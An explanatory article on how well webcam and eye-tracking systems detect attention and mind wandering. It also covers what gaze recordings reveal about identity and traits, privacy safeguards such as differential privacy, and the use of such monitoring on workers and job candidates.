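People can also look straight at something without seeing it. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible thing because attention is on something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. The radiologists were paying close attention to their work, so a system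 that labelled them attentive would have been correct, but their gaze did not prove that they had seen the gorilla. Similarly, an employer can't take a record of a worker looking at a safety warning as proof that the worker saw it.

A reader's mind can also wander while her eyes stay on the page. Schad's doctoral thesis on mindless reading describes finishing a passage and realising that one has no idea what it said. Reichle and colleagues (2010) tracked the eye movements of four people as they read the whole of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. When the readers' minds wandered, their eyes kept moving through the text but rested longer on the words than when they were following the story. Learners' minds wander for about 30 per cent of the time they spend on educational activities, according to a meta-analysis cited in *From the Lab to the Wild* (Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues, 2024).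 A webcam that only checks whether the eyes are on the screen would miss much of this.

People also look away to concentrate, because a face or a busy room takes up mental capacity they need for the problem. Phelps, Doherty-Sneddon and Warnock (2006), in *Helping Children Think*, trained ten five-year-olds to look away while they worked out an answer. These children did better on hard questions than ten untrained children. The size of the benefit is uncertain with groups this small, but earlier experiments had found that looking away helps adults too. Software that flags looking away will therefore raise some of its false alarms when people are thinking hardest, and in an exam these may be most of its false alarms.

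### Do wandering minds move their eyes differently?

If mind wandering changed eye movements consistently, software could detect it even while the person kept looking at the page. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a 2026 article, links mind wandering during reading to fewer and longer fixations, more variable fixation patterns and more frequent blinks. However, when Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025) combined 16 sets of recordings in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, only two of 11 eye-movement measures differed reliably between attentive reading and mind wandering. Readers whose minds wandered skipped more words, a small difference of 0.24 standard deviations, and fixated less often on each word, a large difference of 0.90. Blinks showed almost no difference (0.01). Fixations lasted longer on average, but the estimate was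 uncertain enough that there may be no real difference.

The large difference also seems less reliable than it first appears. It comes from only four sets of recordings, and their results varied widely. In two of the four, both of children, experts judged from plots of the children's eye movements when their minds had wandered, without anyone asking the children what they were thinking about. If experts expect a wandering reader to fixate less often, they will pick out readers who do so, whatever those readers were thinking about.

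Neither sign is much use for webcam monitoring. To count skipped words, software has to know which word a person is looking at, and even a good webcam system is typically off by more than the width of a word. Most of the studies that Mézière and colleagues pooled used infrared trackers taking at least 500 measurements a second. Webcam detectors must rely on cruder signals, such as how widely the gaze is scattered over the screen, or on the rest of the face.

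### How software decides that someone is inattentive

The simplest method is a timer. The software defines a region where the person should be looking, usually the screen plus a margin, and raises a flag if her gaze stays outside it for longer than a set time. A five-second limit would flag our test-taker's six-second look down, but a ten-second limit would not. No fact about attention makes any one limit correct. Driver distraction alerts work similarly, but they are better justified because a driver who isn't looking at the road can't see what is on it.

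The timer also has to tolerate noisy estimates. Six seconds of video at 30 frames per second is 180 frames. If the software misjudges one frame in 50 at random, it has less than a three per cent chance of getting all 180 right, so a timer that restarted after every error would rarely reach six seconds. Developers therefore have to make the timer ignore short interruptions, for instance by requiring only that most frames in a window agree. These choices affect who gets flagged, and the people being monitored are unlikely to know about them.

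The same timer can run on head direction, counting a student as looking away when her face is turned more than, say, 30 degrees from the screen. Some Chinese universities, including Nanjing University, have used a simpler measure, the share of students with their heads up. A head-based rule misses a student who faces the front but lowers her eyes to a phone. It also flags a student who turns her head to read a neighbour's screen because the teacher asked her to.

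The most sophisticated method is a classifier, a model that learns from examples which patterns of gaze, head movement and facial expression go with inattention. It usually outputs a probability of inattention for each short video clip, and a developer chooses the threshold for flagging a clip. What the classifier detects depends on who labelled the examples and how.

In many video collections, observers rated how engaged each person seemed. Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Privacy*, describe a common scale with four levels, from very low to very high engagement. They also mention researchers who labelled people as disengaged only when they looked away from both their monitor and their notes. A classifier trained on those labels could be right 99 per cent of the time by learning only to detect looking away. Its accuracy would not show that people who look away are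 disengaged, because the labels already assume it.

Observers agree much more about obvious cases than about fine distinctions. In *The Faces of Engagement* (Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, 2014), people rated students' engagement from video. On the same kappa scale, their agreement was 0.96 for high against low engagement but 0.56 for four separate levels. The ratings predicted students' scores on a later test about as well as an earlier test did (correlations of 0.47 and 0.44). But raters can agree and still be wrong, because they all see the same outward signs. A student who looks at the lecturer while thinking about something else will look engaged to all of them. The EU's AI Act cites related doubts about the scientific basis for inferring emotions.

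Researchers who study mind wandering therefore ask people to report it. In the probe-caught method, the software occasionally interrupts to ask whether the person was on task. In the self-caught method, people press a key whenever they notice that their mind has drifted. These reports are the best standard available, because nobody has found an objective marker in behaviour or in the brain that identifies mind wandering with certainty. Bühler and colleagues note that the reports consistently correlate with how well people perform. But the key-press method misses episodes that people don't notice. If someone drifts off without realising it, the researchers may label the video of that moment as attentive and train the classifier on it.

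The way researchers cut the clips can also change what a classifier learns. In *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026) trained models on clips from just after a report of mind wandering instead of just before it, and scores rose on all three collections they tested. They attribute this to people visibly returning to the material, for instance by re-reading. However, their attentive examples were still ordinary clips, so a model could have scored well by recognising someone who had just answered a question or pressed a key. The researchers say their interpretation needs checking.

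### How well do webcam detectors work?

Bodonhelyi and colleagues also ran the broadest test so far. They trained 13 kinds of model on 14 collections of recordings and tested them only on people who were not in the training data. The table shows the best model's score on each of the six collections that used facial video or recorded gaze at home, so the figures probably overstate slightly how well the technology works.

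| Recordings | Moments when minds wandered | Flags that were right | Wandering moments caught | Ranking score (50 = guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face video, reading in a US laboratory, 94 people | 37.5% | 43.9% | 88.3% | 60.0 |
| Face video, lecture in a German laboratory, 66 people | 40.5% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 33.2 |
| Face video, lecture at home in Korea, 10 people | 24.3% | 35.4% | 53.5% | 55.5 |
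| Webcam gaze, short stories at home (New Hampshire), 47 people | 30.8% | 37.1% | 83.1% | 62.2 |
| Webcam gaze, reading at home in the US, 111 people | 37.6% | 37.3% | 90.3% | 50.6 |
| Gaze, educational video at home, 95 people | 40.8% | 40.5% | 81.0% | 47.9 |

A detector that flagged moments at random would be right as often as people's minds wandered, so the second and third columns would match. They match almost exactly in the last two rows, but in the first four the detectors beat chance by six to twelve percentage points. The ranking score, usually called AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random moment of mind wandering than to a random attentive one. The German figure of 33.2 is worse than guessing, even though that model's flags were the most accurate in the table. This odd combination suggests the result is unstable.

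The high catch rates come from flagging nearly everyone. From the published accuracy of the detector in the first row, one can work out that it also flagged about seven in ten attentive moments. The usual summary score hides this. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of episodes caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Bodonhelyi and colleagues report that a trained mind-wandering detector reached an F1 of 52.8 per cent on the US home-reading collection, which they count as 25 per cent above chance. They define chance as guessing that flags mind wandering about as often as it occurs. A rule that flagged every moment, without looking at the person, would be right 37.6 per cent of the time and catch every case of mind wandering, for an F1 of about 55 per cent, which is higher than the detector's.

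Older results often look better because researchers put recordings of the same people into both the training and the test data. A model can then learn how a particular person looks when she drifts off, or just recognise her. Bodonhelyi and colleagues name five studies that did this. One of them, which used brain recordings, reported a ranking score of 87.6. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested models on people from the same collection who were not in the training data, the best score was 59.1.

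A product has to work in new places as well as on new people. Bühler and colleagues trained models on webcam videos of 135 American students reading a scientific text in a laboratory, and tested them on 15 Korean students watching a lecture at home. The laboratory examples of mind wandering were ten-second clips that ended four seconds before the key press reporting it, so that the models could not learn from the movement of the hand. The Korean students answered a probe every 40 seconds and reported mind wandering about 17 per cent of the time. The model with the best F1 score caught 82.5 per cent of those episodes, but only 22.4 per cent of its flags were right. Over some 1,200 clips, it raised about 760 flags, of which about 590 were false. Another version's flags were right 28.5 per cent of the time, but it caught fewer than a quarter of the episodes.

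It matters that the models transferred at all, because the task, the room and the country had all changed. The result also shows that a face contains some information about mind wandering. The best models used features from a network trained to recognise facial expressions, which worked better than explicit measurements of gaze, head position and facial movement. Bühler and colleagues point out that a model that never reports mind wandering would be right 70 to 75 per cent of the time on data like theirs, so a system advertised as 75 per cent accurate could be detecting no mind wandering at all.

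More sensors don't reliably solve the problem. *Detecting aware and unaware mind wandering during lecture viewing* reports that a combination of gaze, facial video and physiological signals, from the German collection in the table, detected mind wandering at 40 per cent above chance. When the two kinds were detected separately, the results were 20 per cent above chance for wandering that people were aware of and 14 per cent for wandering they were unaware of. Bodonhelyi and colleagues combined the same signals, and their best model was eight per cent above chance, by a somewhat different measure. They think the gap may come from how each team divided people into training and test groups. If so, neither figure is a safe guide to how such a system would do on a new class.

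Performance can also vary by race. The researchers who collected the New Hampshire recordings predicted mind wandering with a kappa of 0.17 for white participants and 0.04, close to guessing, for Black participants. Predictions of story endings from the same webcams were about equally good for both groups (0.59 and 0.56), so poor gaze estimates alone probably don't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that some people may have felt less comfortable admitting that their minds had wandered, which would make their labels less accurate.

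### Twenty-five flags, seven of them right

Even a much better detector would often flag the wrong person, because most people are attentive most of the time. Suppose that 10 of 100 students in a lecture are inattentive at a given moment, and a detector catches seven of them but wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. Only seven of its 25 flags, or 28 per cent, are right. Its overall accuracy is 79 per cent, lower than the 90 per cent it would score by never flagging anyone.

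The general formula needs three numbers, the share of people who are inattentive (p), the share of those whom the detector catches (s), and the share of attentive people it wrongly flags (f):

share of flags that are right = s p / (s p + f (1 − p))

This detector flags 70 per cent of inattentive students (s = 0.7) and 20 per cent of attentive ones (f = 0.2). If 30 per cent of the students were inattentive, it would be right about 60 per cent of the students it flagged. If only two per cent were, which might be closer to the truth in an important exam, it would be right about roughly seven per cent of them. A vendor who measured the detector's success in a dull lecture therefore can't promise the same in an exam.

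Whether 28 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If the software responds with a short review question, 18 of every 25 flagged students waste a few seconds and the other seven may benefit. Bühler and colleagues cite experiments in which such prompts, triggered by eye tracking, reduced the harm mind wandering does to reading comprehension. If the flag goes into a personnel file or lowers a participation mark, 18 people are wrongly penalised for every seven correctly identified.

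Averaging helps if nobody needs to know which students were inattentive. The detector flags 25 per cent of the class when only 10 per cent are inattentive, but anyone who knows its error rates can correct for this:

estimated share inattentive = (share flagged − f) / (s − f) = (0.25 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.10

Even after correction, an estimate from a single snapshot of 100 students would be rough, because chance alone moves it by about eight percentage points in either direction. Averaging 40 snapshots with independent errors would reduce this to a little over one point. A university could then have a useful estimate for a lecture as a whole, but it still couldn't reliably judge any individual student.

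Averaging one person over time works in the same way, but more slowly. If a system checks two students 40 times each in a lecture, and one is attentive 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, it will flag the first 10 times on average and the second 14 times. In roughly one lecture in five, it would flag the more attentive student at least as often as the other. After 400 checks the averages are 100 and 140, and chance would rarely reverse the order.

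Real data show some of this benefit. When Bühler and colleagues averaged their laboratory predictions for each person, the predicted share of mind wandering correlated at 0.58 with the share that person reported, which accounts for about a third of the differences between people. For the Korean students the correlation was 0.48, and it rose to 0.80 when the researchers lowered the threshold for a flag from 0.5 to 0.3. There were only 15 students, however, and the researchers could see that 0.3 worked better because they had the students' own reports to compare with. An employer without such reports could not find the right threshold. Even a perfect measure of mind wandering would be a poor guide to who is learning, as mind wandering explains only about seven per cent of the variation in learning outcomes.

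Averaging removes only random errors. Suppose that bad lighting in one lecture hall raises the rate of false flags from 20 to 26 per cent, and nobody notices. The corrected estimate for a class with 10 per cent inattentive students then comes out at about 21 per cent, and more snapshots will narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 10. Individual results can be wrong for the same reason. If drooping eyelids or reflections on her glasses raise a student's rate of false flags to 40 per cent, she will collect about 172 flags in 400 checks even if she is attentive 90 per cent of the time. That is far more than the student who was inattentive three times as often.

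Averaging also does not correct a mismatch between gaze and attention. A student who always looks at the ceiling to think will be recorded as inattentive every week, while one who daydreams with her eyes on the lecturer will be recorded as attentive. Comparing a person or a class only with itself cancels constant errors, such as those caused by glasses or a badly placed camera, and is probably the most defensible use of the numbers. But the comparison fails when the activity changes. If a lecturer replaces ten minutes of slides with a problem to solve on paper, the share of students flagged will jump because most will be looking down at their work.

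## What else do gaze recordings reveal, and can technical safeguards limit it?

An attention monitor reduces a gaze recording to a score or a flag, but the same recording can also give clues to a person's identity, interests and sometimes health. Most of the evidence comes from infrared trackers, and much of it from people looking at pictures or videos chosen by researchers. A webcam picks up less detail, but an employer or school can have months of recordings of the same people, which most researchers lack.

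### What researchers have inferred

David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues review many of these findings in *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021). Gaze patterns change with age and differ between men and women. Anxious people look out for threats, depressed people look less at cheerful pictures, and autistic people tend to look less at faces. In clinical studies, pupil responses have given clues to sexual orientation. Body mass index seems to affect how people react to pictures of high- and low-calorie food. Researchers have also used eye movements to tell experts from novices in fields such as chess and surgery. *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking* (2026) describes attempts to infer personality from gaze during everyday activities, product choices and Facebook browsing.

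Many of these findings are differences between group averages, which are weak evidence about any one person. Like attention flags, a test for a rare condition picks out mostly the wrong people. If two in 100 employees have a condition, and a test correctly classifies 80 per cent of those with it and 80 per cent of those without it, only about one in 13 of the people it picks out will have the condition.

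### Recognising people by their eye movements

Researchers have tested identification more thoroughly than any other inference from gaze recordings. In *Eye Know You Too*, Lohr and Komogortsev (2022) used recordings of 322 college-aged people from a laboratory infrared tracker that took 1,000 measurements a second. They trained a neural network on 263 of these people to turn five seconds of eye movement into a list of numbers that would be more similar for two recordings of the same person than for recordings of different people. The network received only the eye's horizontal and vertical speed, with no information about what the person was looking at.

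The researchers then tested the network on the other 59 people, who had read a text in two sessions about half an hour apart. Using five seconds from each session, the network matched 53 of 58 people correctly. They also used it to check whether people were who they claimed to be. When they set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected people as often as it wrongly accepted them, each error rate was 3.7 per cent. When they compared the first recordings with ones made up to three years later, the error rate was still only six to nine per cent, though few participants stayed until the end.

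Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, did a similar test with 9,202 people, who each followed a jumping dot for 20 seconds in a virtual-reality headset that recorded their gaze 72 times a second. The best version let in one impostor in 50,000 and rejected the right person 2.4 per cent of the time. Much of this accuracy came from calibration. At the same strictness, a network given only the calibrated gaze of both eyes rejected the right person 93 per cent of the time. Adding the line through the pupil and the centre of the eyeball cut this to 18 per cent, and longer training reduced it further. That line differs from the line of gaze by the offset of the fovea, which is also what makes calibration necessary, so a stored calibration can help to identify a person.

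Picking one person out of a long list is harder than checking a claimed identity, because every extra name adds another chance of a false match. Lohr and colleagues estimate that their system would do no better than guessing once the list reached about 148,000 people. This limit gives people some protection from being identified in a city, but very little in a company of 500.

Identification also depends on the amount of recording. David-John and colleagues had 18 people look at 50 panoramic pictures in a headset, for 25 seconds each. Software trained on the gaze recordings from three quarters of the pictures identified the viewer from the rest 85 per cent of the time. In another dataset, with 130 people and about eight pictures each, it was right nine per cent of the time, compared with less than one per cent for guessing.

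Linking people across devices is much less reliable. In *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics*, Aziz and Komogortsev (2024) tried to match 21 people's recordings from a laboratory tracker with recordings of the same people from a headset and a pair of tracking glasses. With the headset, the software identified about three people correctly (15 per cent), a result that guessing would equal or beat about one time in 13. With the glasses, it did no better than chance.

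### Guessing interests from a video

In *Eye-2-I*, Ma, Sim and colleagues (2015) tried to infer 37 attributes from eye-tracking recordings, including sex, age group, income, religiosity, personality type and interest in topics such as cars or sport. An infrared tracker recorded 51 people 60 times a second while they watched four videos of about ten minutes each: a documentary, an animation, a satire and a romance. For every shot, the researchers calculated 19 measures, such as the average position and spread of the gaze, the length of fixations and the size of the pupils. One set of classifiers used these measures to guess the attributes, and another combined the guesses from successive shots. After nine minutes of the animation, the guesses were right 89 per cent of the time on average.

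Ma and colleagues compare this average with a chance level of 50 per cent, because each attribute had two possible values. But the groups were uneven, so always choosing the more common answer would be right about 66 per cent of the time on average for the 11 personal traits, and more than 90 per cent for some interests. For each attribute, the software was more accurate than this on at least one of the four videos, but picking the best of four after seeing the results overstates the method's accuracy. The researchers consider 51 people and four videos too few for a firm conclusion about the general population.

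The method also works only for a video that other people with known traits have already watched. This is a serious obstacle for a website with millions of videos, but a small one for an employer, because all employees take the same compulsory course and their personnel files already list ages and job histories that could serve as labels.

### What carries over to a webcam

Inferences that depend on pupil size are the least likely to carry over to webcams. In a webcam image 640 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a face 60 centimetres away gets about nine pixels per centimetre. A pupil four millimetres wide is then less than four pixels across, and a change of half a millimetre is less than half a pixel. Without infrared light, the pupil's edge is also hard to see against a dark iris. A sharper camera would help, but pupils react to the brightness of the screen and the room as well as to what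 a person feels.

Gaze recordings may also reveal a person's identity, even at a low frame rate. Lohr and Komogortsev thinned their recordings to 31 measurements a second, about the rate of a webcam, and retrained the network. The error rate for verifying identity from five seconds of reading rose from 3.7 to 23.4 per cent. With 60 seconds, it fell to 5.1 per cent, but at a strict setting that let in one impostor in 10,000, the system rejected the right person about half the time. A low frame rate is therefore not much protection against a webcam that records for hours.

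A webcam's poor precision probably protects people more. The thinned recordings still came from a laboratory tracker, whereas a webcam estimate is typically off by several degrees. Aziz and Komogortsev failed to identify anyone using glasses with an average error of only 2.1 degrees. However, their network was trained on data from a different device. An employer could train a network on its own webcam recordings, and that network might also learn to recognise a worker's desk, lighting and posture. Researchers have already told people apart with an ordinary smartphone camera, though the participants were following a moving target.

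Webcam recordings might also reveal the interests that Ma and colleagues inferred, though less accurately. Their measures included averages over a whole shot, and random webcam errors partly cancel out in an average. They suggest a standard video camera as an alternative to their infrared tracker but did not test one.

The evidence on mental health is thinner. In *EyeTheia* (2026), 18 people at ordinary laptops saw pairs of pictures, one negative and one neutral, and pressed a key to locate a dot that then replaced one of them. Psychologists use such tasks to study whether threats capture anxious people's attention. But the experiment was meant to compare two webcam trackers and included only healthy participants, so it provides no evidence that a webcam can identify an anxious person. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review of webcam eye tracking, notes that few applied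 studies examine how data quality varies between participants, which anyone using the method to judge individuals would need to know.

When a company has video of someone's face, gaze data reveals little more about her age, sex or ethnicity, because the face shows them more directly. Face recognition can also identify her far more easily than her eye movements can. Gaze data poses a separate risk when the company deletes the video and treats the remaining data as anonymous.

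### Processing on the device, and reporting less

The most common safeguard is to process the video on the user's own device. The software estimates the gaze for each frame, deletes the frame and sends only the result. RealEye, a company that runs webcam eye-tracking studies, states that it never sends the webcam image to its servers or stores it, but it keeps a time and a gaze point for each measurement. Keeping the video on the device protects the person's face, her room and anyone walking behind her. However, software that recognizes people by their eye movements, like Lohr and Komogortsev's, also starts from a series of timed gaze positions.

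Some phone services estimate gaze on a remote server, so the picture has to leave the device. *PrivateGaze* (2024) addresses this case, where the safeguard must remove private attributes from the picture before it reaches the gaze estimator. Earlier researchers added noise to the pixels of eye images to defeat iris recognition, but this does not protect the information in the eye movements.

David-John and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement called a Gatekeeper, in which the eye-tracking system keeps the raw data and gives other programs only specific results, such as how long the user looked at a certain area. On a laptop, the equivalent would be an operating system that reports only whether the user is facing the screen. This would fail if a program also had access to the camera, as exam and video-meeting software normally does, because it could then estimate gaze itself. Headsets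 can also leak gaze less directly, because they save computing power by drawing in detail only the part of the scene the wearer is looking at. *EyeSpy* (2026) demonstrates that a program can infer gaze from the resulting changes in performance without access to gaze data.

A system can also report only group totals, such as 12 of 30 students looking away, but totals can still reveal what individuals did. If all nine members of a team looked away, their manager knows that each of them did. If the manager gets one total for the whole team and another for the team without its newest member, he can subtract to find out whether she looked away.

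### Coarser data and added noise

David-John and colleagues tested three ways of altering gaze data before other programs receive it: keeping fewer measurements, rounding each position to a grid of about six degrees, and shifting each position at random, typically by ten degrees. The table shows how often software could still identify the 18 people and how much each method distorted the measured time a person spent looking at an object.

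| Change to the data | Correctly identified (guessing = 6%) | Typical error in viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | none |
| One measurement in three kept | 79% | 0.006 seconds |
| Positions rounded to a grid | 48% | 0.247 seconds |
| Random noise | 30% | 0.036 seconds |

Lowering the sampling rate barely reduced the data's usefulness, but it protected almost nobody. Keeping one reading every few seconds would remove nearly all the detail of the saccades and could still support a crude attention score, but neither David-John and colleagues nor Lohr and Komogortsev report results for so low a rate. Rounding reduced the data's usefulness the most, with an error longer than a typical fixation. Noise seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, but it interfered with software that predicts where the eyes will be a tenth of a second later. The software's error rose from 4.3 degrees on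 clean data to 9.5 on noisy data, and retraining it on noisy data brought the latter down to 5.4.

Noise of this kind is also easy to undo. Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, point out that anyone who receives noisy gaze positions can smooth them. At 60 measurements a second, averaging over a quarter-second fixation would shrink a ten-degree error to about 2.6 degrees. They recommend adding noise to summary measures instead and using a formal rule to control the amount.

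### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

That rule is differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one entry, for instance one employee's. Let M be a procedure that calculates a result from the records and adds random noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that an employee did or did not look away during a meeting, and then sees a result based on the whole team. The result can make him at most 52.5 per cent sure if ε is 0.1, and at most 73 per cent sure if ε is 1. If ε is 15, e^ε is about 3.3 million, and the rule would allow him to become practically certain.

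The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the answer. One student can change the number of students looking away by at most one, so the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε students. At ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by ten, which makes it useless for a class of 30 but hardly matters for a workforce of 3,000. The protection weakens with each report because the epsilons add up. A daily report with ε = 0.1 reaches a total ε of 25 after 250 working days.

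Steil and colleagues tested the method on 20 people who each read a comic, an online newspaper and a textbook in a headset, for about ten minutes each. They reduced the recordings to 52 measures, such as fixation length and pupil size, and added noise to them. At ε = 15, software guessed a reader's sex about as well as chance and identified the right person 6.4 per cent of the time, against five per cent by guessing. It still identified which of the three documents someone was reading 55 per cent of the time after training on noisy data and about 70 per cent after training on clean data, against 33 per cent by guessing.

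Those results are encouraging, but an ε of 15 guarantees almost no privacy. The noise defeated the software that Steil and colleagues tried, and better software might overcome it. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) reports that the standard methods are vulnerable when the data are correlated. Gaze data are strongly correlated, since the eyes are usually in nearly the same place from one measurement to the next. *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (2025) presents a newer method that aims to hide identity while keeping the data usable for predicting gaze, even at stronger privacy settings.

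Federated training protects a different group, the people whose recordings a developer uses to build a model. Instead of collecting all the recordings in one place, the developer has a server send the current model to each device. The device improves the model using its own recordings and sends back only the changes, which the server averages before repeating the process. The changes can still reveal something about the recordings, so developers may add noise to them or combine many people's changes before the server can read any. Federated training doesn't stop the finished model from scoring the people it is used on.

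### When the employer is meant to see the score

These safeguards rest on assumptions about who the adversary is. David-John and colleagues assume that the eye-tracking platform is trustworthy and the threat comes from programs that receive its data. Steil and colleagues assume a trusted curator who adds the noise before anyone else sees the records. An employer that runs monitoring software on its own laptops may be both the platform and the curator. On-device processing protects an employee less if her employer administers the device.

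Researchers also judge a safeguard by whether the intended use still works. Steil and colleagues wanted software such as a reading assistant to recognise what someone was reading, so they designed the noise to preserve that information. An employee might not want her manager to know that she had a comic open instead of the training manual, but the noise would not hide this. Similarly, an attention monitor that kept its intended accuracy would still produce the attention score.

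Stronger noise does not solve the problem. If a report covers only one named employee, differential privacy limits what it can reveal about her. With ε = 1, a yes-or-no report on whether she looked away could be right at most 73 per cent of the time if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An employer who wanted individual scores would have no reason to buy such a system, and one who had it could recover the truth by averaging many reports. Group totals limit what the employer learns, but only if the groups are large and the employer can't switch individual reports back on.

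The safeguards are still worth having against further uses of the data. If the laptop sends only a daily score, neither the employer nor a hacker can later search the gaze recordings for signs of illness. Safeguards also matter when an employer obtains gaze data recorded elsewhere. David-John and colleagues describe a worker who uses a headset under her own name for job training and under a false name for union meetings. If her employer obtained the gaze data from a meeting, it could compare them with the training data and work out who she was. Adding noise to the data would make this harder, but in their test people were still identified 30 per cent of the time, five times the rate for guessing, which might be enough for an employer looking for a likely suspect.

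Even an attention score stored without video can reveal a disability. Someone with nystagmus may score badly every day whatever she is doing, and her manager may guess why. Deleting the video can also make it harder for her to defend herself. If the software reports that she looked away from the screen for an hour, the video might have shown that she was reading from a second monitor.

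## How is gaze monitoring used on workers, and what does it do to them?

Many employers watch workers through cameras, but there are few publicly confirmed cases of gaze estimation outside vehicles. At desks, the best-documented systems detect faces, phones and empty chairs. Interview software has scored candidates' faces, and vendors now offer to detect cheating from candidates' eye movements. Gaze estimation is routine in trucks, vans and new cars, where it is clearly justified because a driver who looks at a phone for a few seconds can kill someone.

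### Webcams at home and in call centres

Sutherland, an outsourcing company whose staff handle confidential data for other firms, uses software called Sentinel AI to monitor home workers through their webcams. Sutherland told staff in an FAQ written during the Covid-19 pandemic that the webcam takes one photograph every one to five minutes during a shift and none while the computer is locked. The software looks for a second face, a phone or an unauthorised person at the keyboard. It sorts employees into a red zone and a green zone, and team leaders or a central monitoring team decide what to do about those in the red zone. The client helps decide who may see the photographs, such as the employee's manager or a security officer. Sutherland advertises in *Secure Remote Workforces and Protect Data* that the software can also block access to a system when it detects an unauthorised face or object.

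None of this requires estimating gaze, and Sutherland does not describe doing so. One photograph every three minutes would also be a poor measure of attention, since it has only a 1-in-30 chance of catching a six-second look away from the screen. But a person reviewing a photograph can see roughly where someone is looking, and Sutherland treats a child who wanders into the picture more leniently than an adult looking directly at the screen.

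Some of Sutherland's assurances are doubtful. It promises that its software distinguishes a real face from a picture of one with 100 per cent accuracy, but later in the same list of answers it says that AI results can never be 100 per cent accurate with current technology. It also tells people without a private room that a webcam covers no more than about three feet, so a child on a bed behind them won't appear. A camera with the 60-degree view that Sutherland describes would show an area about three and a half metres wide at the far end of a three-metre room.

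A New Jersey woman who had worked from home for Sutherland's healthcare business since 2018 is suing the company, alleging that it dismissed her for objecting to webcam monitoring software, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). She says Sutherland told her in August 2026 that the webcam would photograph her about 160 times a day. Her doctor asked for fewer photographs because the monitoring was worsening her anxiety and her lupus, an autoimmune disease that stress can aggravate. She says the company told her to accept the software, make a six-hour round trip to the office every day or lose her job, and dismissed her on 8 September. These are one side's allegations. If they are true, more accurate software would not have helped her, because she objects to the constant photographs, not to being wrongly flagged.

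The French call-centre company Teleperformance faced similar complaints in 2021. CX Today's *Contact centre agents to be monitored via webcam* describes documents telling staff that webcams would check at random for breaches of work rules, such as eating, looking at a phone or leaving the desk. The system would send a manager a photograph of any breach and store it for 20 days. Workers who needed a drink or the toilet would have to click "break mode" and explain why. Faragher's *Call centre denies webcam monitoring claims* (2021) reports that Teleperformance disputed these accounts and said it would not use the software in Britain.

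A union in Albania complained in late 2020 that the company had put webcams on the desks of people working at home. The country's data protection commissioner found in the union's favour and stopped the remote monitoring, according to Exit.al, an Albanian news site. In Colombia, call-centre workers were pressured to sign contracts allowing cameras in their homes, according to an NBC News investigation summarised in Proximity's *Big Tech call center workers face pressure to accept home surveillance* (2021).

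Workers often don't know whether monitoring software estimates their gaze. The Stack quotes an American worker who told the government about being on camera all day. The worker knew that the software looked for phones pointed at the screen and for people leaving their desks, but the employer had not disclosed what else it tracked. The strongest sign that some employers do track eyes comes from *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), in which the US Government Accountability Office summarised 217 public comments. Commenters listed eye movements, keystrokes and screenshots among the things that monitoring software records. These commenters chose to write in, so their testimony can't show how common eye tracking is or how well it works.

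### Eye contact in job interviews

Employers who hire in large numbers often ask candidates to record answers to set questions, and software can score the recordings before anyone watches them. The best-known seller of this software was the American company HireVue. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that facial movements could make up 29 per cent of a candidate's score. Employers used the scores to rank candidates, who generally did not see them. In 2023 a Massachusetts man who had applied to the pharmacy chain CVS alleged in a lawsuit that software had analysed his eye contact, expressions and voice in a HireVue interview. HireVue had announced in January 2021 that it was dropping facial analysis, saying that it added little to the analysis of candidates' words.

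Scores based on a candidate's appearance can also depend on things unrelated to the job. In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a different product, Retorio, which estimated personality from short videos. Its scores for an actress changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and a bookshelf in the background also changed the scores.

Gaze monitoring has since returned to hiring as a way to detect cheating. A candidate can have an AI model listen to a live interview and display answers to read aloud, and vendors sell software meant to catch this. Vendors advertise that it detects signs such as repeated glances to one side and the back-and-forth eye movements of reading. The recruiter typically gets a warning, sometimes with a marked point in the recording, and decides whether to question or reject the candidate. Buyers can't learn from the advertising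 how often these warnings are right.

The method will probably struggle. A column of text eight centimetres wide, seen from 60 centimetres, spans less than eight degrees, and the eye's jumps along a line are only a degree or two, so a webcam estimate that is off by four degrees on average can't follow them reliably. A careful cheat can also place the text just below the webcam, or use software that redraws her eyes so they seem to face the camera, a feature Nvidia released for video calls in 2023. An honest candidate may look to one side because the interviewer's picture is there, because she is checking her own CV, or because, like the children Phelps and colleagues trained, she thinks better when she isn't looking at a face. The warning could then flag more nervous but honest candidates than cheats.

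### How a distraction warning works

Gaze is more informative about attention in driving than in any other job. Cao and colleagues cite large studies of everyday driving in which drivers were inattentive within the three seconds before about 80 per cent of crashes and 65 per cent of near-crashes. Inattention included drowsiness as well as looking away. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, found that looking away from the road ahead for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk compared with ordinary driving.

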